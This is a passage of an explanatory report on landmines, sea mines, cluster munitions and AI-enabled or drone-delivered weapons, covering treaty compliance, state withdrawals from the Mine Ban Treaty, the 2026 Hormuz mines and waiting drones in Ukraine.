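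If every anchored mine became harmless on breaking loose, as the 1907 convention requires, drifting mines in the Black Sea would have been a much smaller problem. The number found does not show how often the mechanism failed, because crews have good reason to blow up a drifting mine rather than test it. The danger is serious enough that Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey have kept their joint mine countermeasures group going. In July 2026 they agreed to add the protection of critical infrastructure to its work, as Dumitrescu (2026) reported in *Romania, Bulgaria and Turkey expand Black Sea mine countermeasure cooperation*. In October the commander of the Bulgarian navy confirmed that the group would keep looking for mines and drones, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria, Romania and Türkiye to expand tasks in Black Sea* (2026).

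Drones can also drift into neutral waters. InternetUA reports that a Ukrainian naval drone exploded in the Romanian port of Constanța on 5 June 2026 after Russian jamming pushed it off course, injuring no one. The 1907 convention has a rule for mines that break loose from their anchors, but none for weapons that lose their guidance.

### The Strait of Hormuz in 2026

Iran and the United States agree that Iran laid mines in the Strait of Hormuz during their war, which began early in 2026, but there is much less agreement on how many. In April Pentagon officials told lawmakers that clearance would probably take six months, according to PBS's *U.S. says it's clearing Iranian mines in latest push*. In May a spokesman for US Central Command told CBS News that Iran had laid mines, "though not extensively". The International Maritime Organization, the United Nations shipping agency, estimated in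 June that there were about 80 in the historic shipping lanes, according to Bloomberg's *IMO Estimates There Are 80 Mines in Hormuz's Shipping Lanes* (2026).

Iran agreed over the summer to remove its mines, but the agreement collapsed and Iran never removed them, according to the Axios report *Trump* (2026). American forces and private contractors swept the main lane instead, and by late August they had cleared more than 200 mine-like objects from it. US officials said only 11 of these were real mines, and that Iran had properly deployed just a few of those, according to Axios' *That sucker is open* (2026). By that count, about 95% of the suspicious objects were not mines, much as most of a deminer's signals on land come from scrap metal.

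The count of 11 comes from a government that wanted ships to return, so it may be too low. But the June figure was estimated before anyone had examined the objects, and early estimates of mine numbers tend to be too high, as in Mozambique.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads Central Command, announced on 27 August that the recognised shipping lanes in the Strait of Hormuz were clear. President Trump had made the broader claim that no mines remained in the strait's international waters. The Joint Maritime Information Center, a naval body that advises merchant ships, was still warning of drifting or uncharted mines in and near the lanes (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Military Says It Has Cleared Iran's Mines From Strait of Hormuz*). Sources told Bloomberg that currents had moved some mines and that crews had not found them all, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *США не вдалося знайти та знешкодити всі встановлені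 Іраном міни* (2026).

After the Vietnam War, the side that had laid the mines wanted to prove the water safe, but Iran gains if shipowners remain afraid. Its deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, replied to Trump that "no one except Iran knows the locations of these mines" (Task & Purpose, 2026). An analyst named Salisbury had predicted this in April, telling PBS that Iran would only have to say the Americans had not found every mine.

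In October Iran said that ships were hitting mines, and the US military denied it (Hilotin, 2026, *US military rejects Iranian mine-strike claims, says Hormuz transit lanes remain 'clear'*). By late November Iran's Revolutionary Guards were making such claims daily, and naval experts doubted them (Stickings and Watkins, 2026, *Iran exaggerates Hormuz sea mine threat but uses fear to tighten grip*).

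JMIC (2026) still rated the threat in the strait as severe on 12 November and told crews to watch for new mining. About 34 ships a day were crossing with American help and perhaps ten more without it, compared with about 138 a day in 2025. Mines account for only part of the drop, because Iran was also firing on tankers.

Iran probably has bottom, anchored and drifting mines, according to Defense News' *How the US military could clear mines from the Strait of Hormuz*. None of the governments involved appears to have said whether the mines in the strait have shut-off timers. If they do, only Iran knows the settings, and shipowners have little reason to trust what it tells them. Other people can rely on a timer only if they know when it runs out and believe it works.

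### Weapons designed to wait on the seabed

The American CAPTOR mine of the Cold War was a Mark 46 torpedo inside an anchored capsule. Its sensors detected passing submarines by sound and distinguished them from surface ships. The capsule then released the torpedo, which homed in on the submarine. Because the torpedo could travel, one CAPTOR covered several times the radius of an ordinary mine, according to McCoy. The US Navy has retired CAPTOR and since worked on a successor, Hammerhead, built around the newer Mark 54 torpedo.

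The US Navy has published little about how either weapon shuts down. Each can work only until its battery runs out, as with a sensor-fuzed land mine. But a weapon designed to wait longer needs a longer-lasting battery, so it also stays active longer. The torpedo's warhead remains in the capsule after the battery dies. In deep water it is unlikely to hurt anyone, though a trawler could bring it up in its nets.

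The 1907 convention forbids torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their target, so the torpedo in a CAPTOR mine would have to become harmless if it missed. The convention sets no limit on how long the capsule may wait, because the capsule is not a contact mine.

By contrast, Upward Falling Payloads, a programme announced in 2013 by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, planned to leave containers inactive on the deep ocean floor for years, until a remote signal released their contents to the surface. DARPA said that it was not a weapons programme, and described payloads such as sensors and communications equipment. A weapon built on the same principle would stay inactive if its owner lost contact with it or ceased to exist. But its explosive would still be on the seabed, and its safety would depend on nobody else being able to send the signal.

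## Have states kept their promises to clear and to limit these weapons?

Nearly every member of the Mine Ban Treaty that had stockpiled antipersonnel mines has destroyed its stockpile, but about half of the members with mines in the ground have not finished clearing them. The same governments made both promises when they joined, so differences in goodwill explain little of the gap.

### The ten-year deadline and its extensions

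Article 5 of the treaty gives each member ten years to clear every mined area under its control, counted from the day the treaty takes effect for that member. A state that cannot finish may ask for up to ten more years, but it has to explain why it needs them and how the delay will affect people living nearby. A committee of four members studies the request, and the treaty's members then decide by majority at a joint meeting. The state can apply again when the extension runs out, and the treaty does not limit how often.

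Cambodia had a duty to clear its anti-personnel mines within ten years, by the start of 2010. In December 2025 the members approved its third extension, which lasts until the end of 2030, according to AKP's *Cambodia's Third Extension Request to Complete Anti-Personnel Mine Clearance Approved* (2025), a report by the Cambodian state news agency. If Cambodia meets the new deadline, it will have taken 31 years to fulfil this duty.

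Angola asked the same meeting for five more years to clear its mines. *Status of implementation of the Convention by States Parties, Progress Report 2024-2025* (2025), an official review under the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, reports that Angola released 5.5 km² of land in 2024 and had 57 km² left. At that pace, Angola needs a little over ten years, twice what it asked for. Its government blames a shortage of money, missing minefield records and mines that contain very little metal.

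Argentina also asked for three more years, although it has no minefields of its own to clear. It claims the Falkland Islands, where British-funded teams removed the last known mines in 2020. Argentina reported that it could not do the work itself because it did not control the area.

Between 1999, when the treaty took effect, and December 2025, 31 members finished clearance, according to *Civilian Landmine Casualties Escalate* (2025), a statement by ICBL, the campaign that publishes the Monitor. Oman finished in 2025, the first member to do so since 2020. The official review listed 34 members still working on clearance in late 2025. One of them, Croatia, had finished by June 2026, according to the Norwegian People's Aid (NPA) statement *Intersessional meetings of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026).

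At a 2014 conference in Maputo, members of the Mine Ban Treaty set a goal of clearing all their mined land by 2025. Only five finished in the next eleven years. At that rate the other 34 would need about 75 years, but this is a crude estimate, because about a dozen of them have less than 5 km² left and could finish quickly with enough money. "2030 seems to be the new 2025," Katrin Atkins, a researcher on the Landmine Monitor, told UN News. Members now aim to make as much progress as they can by 2029.

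A declaration that clearance is complete is not always final. Algeria found previously unknown mined areas after declaring that it had finished. It treats these areas as leftover contamination and has no current clearance deadline, according to Mine Action Review's *SRAAP Results of 2025 monitoring relating to survey and clearance*.

The treaty has no penalty for missing a deadline and no limit on renewals, so critics can fairly call the deadline weak. But extension requests do make governments plan. Of the 13 states that had applied by October 2025, all except Argentina submitted a work plan covering several years, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. If there were a penalty, states certain to miss their deadlines might have stopped reporting. Even without one, only 79 of the 163 members that owed a yearly report in 2025 had filed it by the time of the official review.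 These reports are the main source for judging compliance.

### Clearing cluster munitions

The Convention on Cluster Munitions has the same ten-year deadline but limits each extension to five years. Eleven members have finished clearing their land, most recently Bosnia and Herzegovina in 2023, according to Cluster Munition Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Ten still have contaminated land. In September 2026, shortly before the members met in Laos to review the convention, MAG reported that none of the remaining states was on track to finish by the meeting.

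Contaminated member states released 114 km² of land in 2025, over 15% more than the year before, according to Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026). But money and peaceful conditions don't guarantee fast clearance. Germany's only contaminated area is military land closed to the public, and Germany has not finished clearing it either.

### Why states empty their depots but not their minefields

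The Mine Ban Treaty gives members four years to destroy their stockpiles. Ninety-four states have done so, destroying more than 55 million antipersonnel mines, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025). Greece missed its 2008 deadline and Ukraine its 2010 deadline, and both are still in breach. Greece began sending its mines to Croatia for destruction in 2024, but the work paused in 2025.

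The record on cluster munitions is even better. Forty-two members have destroyed every cluster munition they declared, a total of 1.49 million weapons containing 179 million submunitions. Peru was the last to finish, in December 2023.

Members of the Mine Ban Treaty destroyed at least 105,640 antipersonnel mines while surveying and clearing land in 2024. If the 55 million mines they have destroyed from stockpiles had been in the ground, removing them at that rate would have taken about 520 years.

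An army knows where its depots are and roughly how many mines they hold. A minister can order the mines destroyed, pay a contractor and count the crates at the end, without needing foreign donors or an enemy's maps. The four-year deadline for destroying stockpiles is also short enough that the government that joined the treaty may still be in office. A clearance programme has none of these advantages. Angola, for example, has to search for mines that nobody recorded.

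The good stockpile record partly reflects which states joined. Most governments that joined had already decided they could do without the weapon, and those that wanted to keep it stayed out. The record therefore shows that states can keep this kind of promise, but not that Russia or India would if they signed.

A state can rebuild a destroyed stockpile far more easily than it can undo the harm from mines already laid. Finland destroyed more than a million antipersonnel mines after joining the Mine Ban Treaty, and it now plans to make new ones.

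The treaty's one exception for stockpiles, which lets members keep mines for training deminers, has proved hard to police. The number kept must be the minimum absolutely necessary, but neither the treaty nor its members have set a figure, so Bangladesh can say that it complies while keeping 12,050 mines, none of which it used in 2024.

### Recording, marking and sharing what was left

Amended Protocol II binds several military powers that have not joined the Mine Ban Treaty. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, they include India, Israel, Pakistan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. China is also among them. Cuba and Uzbekistan accept only the weaker 1980 version of the protocol. Iran, North Korea and Syria are not bound by any treaty on antipersonnel mines.

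For hand-laid mines, the protocol requires a record of their position measured from at least two reference points, their number and type, the date, and any anti-handling devices. For scatterable mines, an estimated area is enough, but the record must give the self-destruct time. Hand-laid antipersonnel mines that do not expire are legal only inside an area that soldiers fence, mark and watch. When the fighting stops, each side must give its records to the other and to the United Nations, subject to the security exceptions described earlier.

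China, Pakistan and Russia were among the states that used the nine-year delay for older mines, which ended in December 2007 at the latest. During the delay, the protocol still required them to use as few non-compliant mines as feasible, and it did not allow them to scatter antipersonnel mines that could neither self-destruct nor self-deactivate.

Little is known about whether the parties comply. The protocol has no inspectors, and its parties report on themselves and meet once a year. If one suspects another of a breach, it can ask for consultations. The duty to hand over records begins only after active hostilities end, so nobody outside the Russian army can yet say how well Russia has recorded its minefields in Ukraine. The poor records in Bosnia and Angola show why the rule was needed, but they come mostly from wars fought before the protocol took effect, so they do not show whether armies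 now follow it.

Drones may cause a new kind of breach. MAG reports growing concern about armed drones that deliver antipersonnel mines. The protocol treats any mine dropped from an aircraft as scatterable, and on a plain reading a drone is an aircraft. On that reading, the protocol allows an old pressure mine with no self-destruct timer in a fenced field but prohibits dropping the same mine from a drone.

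Protocol V sets similar duties for unexploded shells and submunitions, in softer language. A party must record what it fired "to the maximum extent possible and as far as practicable". After the fighting, whoever controls the ground must clear it, and a party that used the weapons there but no longer controls the ground must help where feasible. These duties cover only remnants left after the protocol took effect in 2006, so they do not apply to the American submunitions in Laos.

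Israel's cluster strikes on Lebanon show what can happen without such a rule. The war ended in August 2006, three months before the protocol took effect, and Israel has not joined the protocol. Israel gave the United Nations its strike data only in May 2009, so for almost three years clearance teams had to find the sites from craters, empty shells and what residents told them.

Armenia and Azerbaijan had no such treaty duty either, since neither has joined the CCW. In 2021, Azerbaijan exchanged prisoners for minefield maps that Amended Protocol II would have obliged Armenia to hand over at the end of the fighting, subject to the same security exceptions.

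### Why the 1997 negotiators refused an exception

After the CCW failed to agree on a total ban, the governments that wanted one negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty separately and finished it in Oslo in September 1997. The United States joined the talks late and asked for an exception for Korea, the right to delay compliance for nine years, and a definition that would let it keep the self-destructing antipersonnel mines that it packs with anti-vehicle mines, as in the Gator.

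American negotiators argued that the antipersonnel mines in systems like Gator protect the anti-vehicle mines from enemy soldiers who come to lift them. The draft treaty already allowed anti-handling devices, which do the same job, so banning the mines seemed inconsistent. The argument has some force, but an anti-handling device goes off when someone tampers with one particular mine, while a Gator antipersonnel mine goes off when anyone disturbs its tripwires, including a person who doesn't know that an anti-vehicle mine is nearby.

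The other governments refused. Amended Protocol II defines an antipersonnel mine as one "primarily designed" to be set off by a person. The negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty dropped the word "primarily" so that no state could claim its mine had some other main purpose. The treaty also forbids reservations, which would let a state join but opt out of part of it.

The ban made no exception for expiring mines, partly for reasons of fairness. Such an exception would have let rich armies keep their weapons while poor armies, which mostly owned pressure mines, gave theirs up, and many poorer countries would then have had little reason to join. Supporters of the ban also expected one exception to lead to others, since South Korea was not the only state with a dangerous border. A ban on every antipersonnel mine is also much easier to check than a rule about timers, because any such mine found in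 a depot is a violation.

None of these reasons depends on how often timers fail. The American case was strong on the danger of each mine, because expiry removes about 95% of that danger even on pessimistic assumptions. The negotiators gave up that gain, and American membership, for a simpler rule that more states would accept. The rule seems to have influenced even the United States, which rejected it. In the 25 years after the treaty, American forces are known to have used antipersonnel mines only once, a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002. This may also be partly because they rarely had to hold a line against a large army in the wars they were fighting.

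### American policy from 1992 to 2026

The United States ratified Amended Protocol II in 1999 but has joined neither ban, so its policy on both weapons depends on decisions by presidents and defence secretaries.

| Year | Weapon | American decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Antipersonnel mines | Stops exports |
| 1998 | Antipersonnel mines | Clinton aims to join the treaty by 2006 if the army finds alternatives |
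| 2004 | All landmines | Bush drops that aim and decides to keep only mines that expire |
| 2008 | Cluster munitions | After 2018, forces may use only those that leave no more than 1% unexploded |
| 2014 | Antipersonnel mines | Obama ends use outside the Korean Peninsula |
| 2017 | Cluster munitions | The Pentagon drops the 2018 deadline |
| 2020 | Antipersonnel mines | Trump allows expiring mines anywhere |
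| 2022 | Antipersonnel mines | Biden restores the limit to Korea and rules out exports |
| 2023–24 | Cluster munitions | Biden sends them to Ukraine at least seven times |
| 2024 | Antipersonnel mines | Biden sends them to Ukraine twice |

Every president since Clinton has changed US landmine policy. In December 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, reportedly reversed the Biden policy in a memo that ended the rule limiting mine use to Korea.

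The 2024 US transfers of antipersonnel mines to Ukraine contradicted the Biden administration's 2022 policy. Officials told reporters that the mines were "non-persistent", meaning they expire, but the announcements did not disclose types or quantities, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Ukraine had promised under the Mine Ban Treaty never to acquire antipersonnel mines, whether or not they expire.

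The Pentagon's 2008 rule on cluster munitions set a single failure rate and gave industry ten years to develop weapons that would leave no more than 1% unexploded. The Pentagon then dropped the deadline because it did not have enough compliant weapons to replace the old stock. When the war in Ukraine created a need for shells, the United States sent old ones that did not meet the 1% standard, and Biden used a waiver to bypass a similar limit that Congress had set for exports. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the United States and Türkiye disclosed plans in 2026 to transfer more cluster munitions to Ukraine.

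### Five states leave the Mine Ban Treaty

A member can leave the Mine Ban Treaty by giving six months' notice, and five gave notice in 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania did so on 27 June, which set their exit for 27 December, according to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor. Finland gave notice on 10 July and left on 10 January 2026. Poland gave notice on 20 August and left on 20 February 2026.

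These five were the first members to leave the treaty. The Marshall Islands, Tonga and Lebanon joined at about the same time, so it still has 162 members, according to MAG.

The defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty in a joint statement in March 2025. They wrote that military threats to the NATO countries bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that their forces needed "flexibility and freedom of choice" in how to defend the alliance's eastern flank. Finland's prime minister said the country faced no immediate military threat but wanted to be able to prepare for a changing situation. Finland, Lithuania and Poland have indicated they will produce antipersonnel mines.

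Defenders of the treaty replied partly by quoting the countries' own officers, whose statements the Monitor collected. Latvia's armed forces had assessed in January 2024 whether to leave and advised against it. Their commander, Leonīds Kalniņš, said that mines were only a small part of a barrier, did little against mechanised infantry and would need guarding around the clock in peacetime. In December 2024 Estonia's commander, Andrus Merilo, told a parliamentary committee that there was currently no need to withdraw. Finland's forces had said in 2022 that they did not consider the mines a critical capability.

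These statements are good evidence because they come from the people who would use the weapon. But they don't fully answer the ministers, who were asking for the option to use mines in an invasion, not for a minefield now. Merilo spoke only of current needs, and European doubts about American protection grew in the following months. Settling the matter would take evidence that antipersonnel mines would not help much even during an invasion, and the studies of Ukraine are too limited to provide it.

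Defenders of the treaty also argue that withdrawals could weaken other states' commitment to it. The president of the ICRC, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned that the global consensus against these mines was starting to fracture, and rejected the idea that any of them are safe. Norwegian People's Aid pointed to Lebanon, which joined the treaty during a conflict on its own territory. If the threat from Russia justifies leaving, many states with a stronger neighbour could make the same case.

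The five states remain bound by Amended Protocol II. Its marking rule requires them to guard any long-lived antipersonnel mines they lay around the clock, which Kalniņš thought would take too many people. Any mines they scatter must meet the self-destruct standard. If the five follow these rules, their minefields should do much less harm to civilians than those in Bosnia or Cambodia. An invasion would be the hardest test, because the protocol excuses an army from guarding a minefield when enemy action forces it out of the area.

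Lithuania left the Convention on Cluster Munitions on 6 March 2025, the first state to do so. Its government argued that it needed every effective weapon to deter Russia, and that a country that might have to fight a larger army should not give up a weapon its opponent uses freely.

### Ukraine's attempt to suspend the treaty

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because, under Article 20, if a state is at war when its six months' notice ends, its withdrawal does not take effect until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty's operation, and its parliament backed the decision with a law.

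Ukraine relies on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which in some cases lets a state withdraw from or suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that it did not foresee. According to the Ukrainian bill, Ukraine accepted the mine ban relying on the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States promised not to use force against Ukraine. Russia has since broken that promise.

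The Monitor rejects Ukraine's claim that it can suspend the Mine Ban Treaty while at war. Members promised never to use antipersonnel mines "under any circumstances", and the treaty bars reservations and wartime withdrawal. Ukraine knew this when it ratified. The Monitor also argues that Article 73 of the Vienna Convention rules out the claim during an armed conflict. That argument looks weaker than the others, because Article 73 leaves open how war affects treaties. The Mine Ban Treaty's own text is much clearer, since its bar on wartime withdrawal would be pointless if a state at war could suspend the treaty instead.

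In December 2025 the other members also rejected Ukraine's suspension and reaffirmed that the treaty applies during war, according to NPA's *States Parties Affirm*. Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia were among those that also filed formal objections. Ukraine's position is easier to understand politically than to defend legally. Russia has never joined the treaty and has mined large parts of Ukraine, so the ban restrains only the state under attack. There were growing signs in 2024 and 2025 that Ukraine was using antipersonnel mines, though the scale is unclear.

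### Who still uses these weapons

States that never joined the bans account for most of the recent use. Between mid-2024 and October 2025, Russia and Myanmar used antipersonnel mines extensively, and Iran and North Korea laid them along their borders. Armed groups also used them in ten states that belong to the mine ban treaty, mostly in and around the Sahel, where governments that keep the treaty still have to care for mine victims. Human Rights Watch reports no confirmed use of cluster munitions by any member of the convention banning them since states adopted it in 2008.

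The hardest recent case on mines involves two members of the Mine Ban Treaty, Cambodia and Thailand. On 16 July 2025 three Thai soldiers on a regular patrol route stepped on a mine near the Cambodian border. More explosions injured Thai soldiers over the following weeks, and the two countries fought for four days in late July. Thailand said that Cambodian troops had recently laid Soviet-designed PMN-2 mines. Cambodia replied that the mines were old and lay on its side of the border.

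The physical evidence favours Thailand. A British mine expert who had worked in Cambodia judged from photographs that the mines had been in the ground for a few months at most. James Madison University's ageing study found that none of the PMN-2s it examined from Cambodia's wet soil seemed able to work. However, mines in drier or better-drained ground might have lasted longer, and the expert relied on photographs from one party to the dispute rather than an independent inspection.

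Thailand used the treaty's procedure for such disputes, asking Cambodia for clarification through the UN Secretary-General, and Cambodia answered in October. The treaty also lets its members send a fact-finding mission by majority vote. At their December 2025 meeting, the members "took note" of both countries' views, according to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Final report* (2025). Thailand had used cluster munitions against Cambodia during the same conflict. This broke no treaty, because Thailand has never joined the convention that bans them.

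## Would AI-enabled weapons last longer than mines, or not as long?

An AI-enabled weapon, meaning one whose software has learned from examples to recognise targets, would probably stop attacking people much sooner than a pressure mine. Unlike the mine, it needs electricity to find a target. But its explosive would last about as long as a mine's. Most AI-enabled weapons in use are drones, and most of the evidence about them comes from the war in Ukraine.

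| Property | Mine | AI-enabled drone | Which is worse after a war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power supply | None, or a battery that lasts months or years | Under an hour or so in the air, days or weeks on the ground, longer with a solar panel | Mine |
| Movement | Stays put, apart from floods and landslides | Flies tens of kilometres and can crash anywhere on the way | Drone |
| Communications | Usually none | Radio, a cable or, in some new types, none | Depends on the link |
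| Target recognition | A fixed weight or magnetic signal | Camera and trained software | Unclear |
| Unit cost and number | A few dollars to about $50; millions in the ground | Hundreds of dollars or more; tens of thousands of drones a month from one maker | Mine, so far |
| Traceability | Often the type, rarely the user | Chips, code and stored images | Mine |
| What remains when the electronics die | The explosive, sometimes with a working mechanical fuze | The warhead, with a fuze in unknown condition | About equal |

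Power supply and target recognition determine how long a weapon keeps working as designed. The last row covers weapons that have failed but can still explode. Movement, numbers and traceability affect whether anyone will find an abandoned weapon and take responsibility for it.

### Drones that land and wait

A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small quadcopter that a pilot steers using an onboard camera, often straight into a target. Since the summer of 2025, Russian and then Ukrainian units have landed these drones beside roads and left them, mostly switched off, until a target came past. Ukrainian soldiers call them *zhduny*, "those who wait". *Waiting drones*, an account by the drone manufacturer RSI Europe, describes the first ones as ordinary FPV drones with small landing legs. Later versions have circuit boards that cut the power to most of the electronics, and many receive their commands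 through a fibre-optic cable that the drone unrolls as it flies.

In these drone ambushes, a person chooses the target. Charter 97's *The AFU Showed How They Trapped The Russian Military In A Trap* (2026) describes a Ukrainian video in which a waiting drone takes off only after a reconnaissance drone spots Russian vehicles. Militarnyi's *Ambush Revealed* reports that the Russian drones a Ukrainian brigade found along a road in October 2025 worked the same way.

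Claims about how long these drones can wait differ widely. Mindaugas Malcius, an analyst at RSI Europe, says they can theoretically wait up to a week, but that operators usually need only four to eight hours. The Ukrainian manufacturer TAF Industries, which has mass-produced its drones since December 2025, says they can wait 14 days with only the radio receiver on and still have enough charge to attack, according to Konyk (2026) in *Ukrainian company unveils mass-produced drone that can lie in wait for targets*. A Russian developer claims a month in summer and a week in winter, according to Khomenko in *What Are Russia's "Sleeper Drones"*. Most of these figures come from manufacturers, but even the longest is far shorter than the 37 years after which mines in the Falklands still worked.

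The wait would be much shorter if the drone had to look for targets itself. Suppose a drone can spend 100 watt-hours of its battery on waiting and still have enough left to attack:

- Radio receiver only, at 0.3 watts: 100 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 333 hours, or 14 days.
- Onboard computer running recognition software all the time, at 10 watts: 100 ÷ 10 = 10 hours.
- Simple vibration sensor that wakes the computer, at 0.01 watts: 100 ÷ 0.01 = 10,000 hours, or about 14 months.

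These inputs are rough. The first fits TAF's claim, and the second is typical of the small Nvidia computers that investigators have found in Russian drones. The third uses the same idea as the American M93 Hornet mine, which listens for a vehicle before launching anything. A waiting drone built this way could last over a year without a solar panel. Malcius expects later versions to recognise vehicle types by computer vision, and RSI Europe says the technology behind waiting drones isn't exceptionally complex.

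In July 2025 the Ukrainian radio specialist Serhii Beskrestnov published a picture of a Russian FPV drone with a folding solar panel, and said it was not the first. The panel can't power flight, but it lets the drone wait longer, according to Khrystoforov (2025), in *Russian FPV drones with solar panels spotted on front line*. Small Wars Journal (2025), in *Solar-powered ambush drones can wait for targets like land mines*, reported that New Scientist had called such drones a new type of land mine and had written that they could lurk indefinitely.

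A solar panel that averages half a watt over day and night could power a 0.3-watt receiver "indefinitely", but dirt, snow, leaves and water would reduce the panel's output, and batteries age. DroneXL's *Russian solar powered ambush drones* (2025) called the design rudimentary and noted that the panels might block air from the rotors. The solar drone is good evidence that soldiers want longer waits, but weak evidence that they have achieved them, because none of these reports gives a measured waiting time.

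A current drone that waits on the ground attacks only when someone tells it to. If its operator is killed, or goes home when the war ends, it stays there until its battery runs out. A pressure mine needs no operator and can explode until someone removes it. The drone's need for an operator matters more than its battery life, and would disappear if software took over the operator's job.

Armies were still using the tactic in late 2026. Lenta.ru (2026), a Russian news site, reported in October that Russian troops had used fibre-optic waiting drones against Ukrainian stores of drones and ammunition. In November another Russian site, Pronedra (2026), described Ukrainian drones on electricity pylons and more than ten on the roof of a damaged school. Pronedra is a weak source on one side of the war, but if its report is right, some of these drones will be in places where a deminer with a metal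 detector would not normally look.

### Attacks in which software picked the target

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone, a cheap, simple plywood model, exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack, which relied on Ukrainian experts who examined the wreckage. The drones in the group had cameras and small Nvidia computers but no antennas. A person had chosen the petrol station as the destination, and software was to choose the exact object to hit on the final approach. According to The Insider, the system had learned to recognise propane tanks, but the drone failed to steer round a nearby building and exploded before it reached the station.

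Russia had already used another AI-guided drone, the V2U, to attack petrol stations in Kharkiv. The city's mayor counted 15 attacks on 11 stations in one week, according to Gwara Media's *Russia attacks 11 gas stations in Kharkiv over week, mayor says* (2026). Some of the drones fell nearby without exploding. Ukrainian analysts found no parts in the V2U that would let an operator control it, and Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, concludes that it is probably fully autonomous.

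A person could, for example, tell such a drone to fly in a given direction, show it what a warehouse looks like, and have it attack the first one it detects, Beskrestnov said, according to Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026). He said Russia was ahead in using these drones at scale because it had put the software on its cheapest model.

Ukraine has used similar software. A Ukrainian manufacturer confirmed that about two years earlier, in a one-off test near Bakhmut, it had sent ten quadcopters towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met. The drones killed two Russian soldiers, according to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026). Ukrainian units also fly a drone called the Hornet, unrelated to the American mine of the same name. An analyst says in Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is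 attacking Russian convoys* that the Hornet can recognise a Russian truck and select it even after losing contact with its pilot.

Each of these drones flies until it hits something or crashes, so none can go on attacking people after a war. Drones that wait on the ground last longer, but a person still picks their targets. An AI-enabled weapon that lasted as long as a mine would have to wait on the ground and pick its own targets, and these reports don't describe anyone fielding one yet.

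### Mines that drones deliver

Drones have also made ordinary mines much easier to lay. The whole landmine record applies directly to these mines, because no trained software is involved. The drone's crew chooses the road or field, and the fuze sets off the mine.

A Ukrainian engineering battalion laid more than 3,000 munitions on one sector within a week, according to its acting commander, "Donbas" (ArmyInform, *Within a week, we laid 3,000 mines*, 2026). The aim was to push Russian assaults towards ground that Ukrainian weapons already covered, which is an old use of minefields. At that rate, the battalion would take about eight weeks to lay as many mines as Argentina left in the Falklands, which took 38 years to clear. Ukraine's Support Forces Command said that remote mining, mostly by drones and ground robots, killed 678 Russian soldiers in February 2026 (Konyk, *Ukrainian forces killed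 nearly 700 Russian troops using remote mining in February*, 2026). That number comes from one of the armies, but if it is even roughly right, it weakens the argument that mines have lost their military value.

These mines are cheap. The Economist reported that a Ukrainian drone unit was raising money for 20,000 copies of a Russian drone-dropped mine at $50 each. The mines' magnetic sensors can respond to a person carrying metal, and many also have sensors that set off the mine if someone moves it.

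Russia has laid mines farther behind the front with Shaheds, Iranian-designed long-range attack drones. They have dropped the PTM-3, a Soviet anti-vehicle mine with a magnetic fuze. The mine arms itself 60 seconds after landing and fires when a vehicle passes, according to *Russia's Shahed-136 Drones Are Laying Anti-Tank Mines* (Altman and Rogoway, 2025). Ukrainian police warned drivers of farm machinery in particular, because a magnetic fuze responds to a tractor much as it does to a tank. In January 2026, according to Beskrestnov, about half the Shaheds that attacked the railway between Kovel and Kyiv carried magnetic mines and dropped them into the snow. *Russian forces hit Ukraine with Shahed drones carrying magnetic mines* (OSINTukraine, 2026) quotes a warning that the mines deactivate only after several days. If the warning is right and the mechanism works, they should be harmless long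 before the war ends.

Ukrainian strike drones also drop mines on highways in Russian-occupied southern Ukraine. These mines led to travel restrictions on part of the R-280 in May 2026, according to the Singapore research school RSIS (2026).

Other drone-delivered devices work against people on foot. Human Rights Watch reported that Russian forces modified commercial quadcopters to scatter antipersonnel mines around Kherson, killing dozens of civilians and injuring hundreds. In the Sumy region, Russian forces dropped small, light bags of explosives that go off under pressure or when someone comes near (RBC-Ukraine's *Russia remotely mines Ukraine's Sumy region using drones* (2026)).

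Many mines dropped from the air stay on the surface, where drones and sensors can find them more easily than buried mines, according to Global Issues' *Deminers race to keep up with military technology* (2026). This advantage for deminers is largest on a bare road and shrinks in snow, tall grass or, as in Kuwait, blowing sand. But the UN Mine Action Service's *Ukraine* warns that remotely delivered mines can contaminate land again after teams have cleared it.

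A drone could also record exactly where it drops each mine, which an artillery battery cannot do. Donbas says his pilots can place a mine on a road from 80 metres up. But precise placement helps clearance teams only if the unit saves the coordinates and later hands them over, and armies have a poor record on both.

### Sentry guns and networked minefields

Sentry guns are more likely than mines to stop working when their crews leave. South Korea tested one, the SGR-A1, along the DMZ around 2010. It detects people with cameras and heat sensors. The makers said that an operator had to approve each shot, though some accounts described an automatic mode. In either mode, a sentry gun needs outside power, ammunition and regular maintenance, so an abandoned one would probably stop working within days or weeks. It would leave cartridges behind instead of a buried charge.

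A networked minefield connects its munitions to a soldier at a control station. In the American Spider system, tripwires report an intruder and the soldier decides whether to fire, so the munitions should do nothing if the soldier leaves. An early design also had a "battlefield override", which let the tripwires fire the munitions directly, but the army later dropped it. With the override on, Spider would have worked like an ordinary minefield, except that it ran on batteries. Whether a networked minefield stays dangerous after a war can therefore depend on one setting, which a departing unit may forget to turn off or choose to leave on.

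Neither system is new or needs machine learning, and the armed ground robots in Ukraine generally have remote operators. There is much less field evidence about any of these weapons than about drones and mines, so the judgement that they would fail quickly is based on how they work.

### Warheads that did not explode

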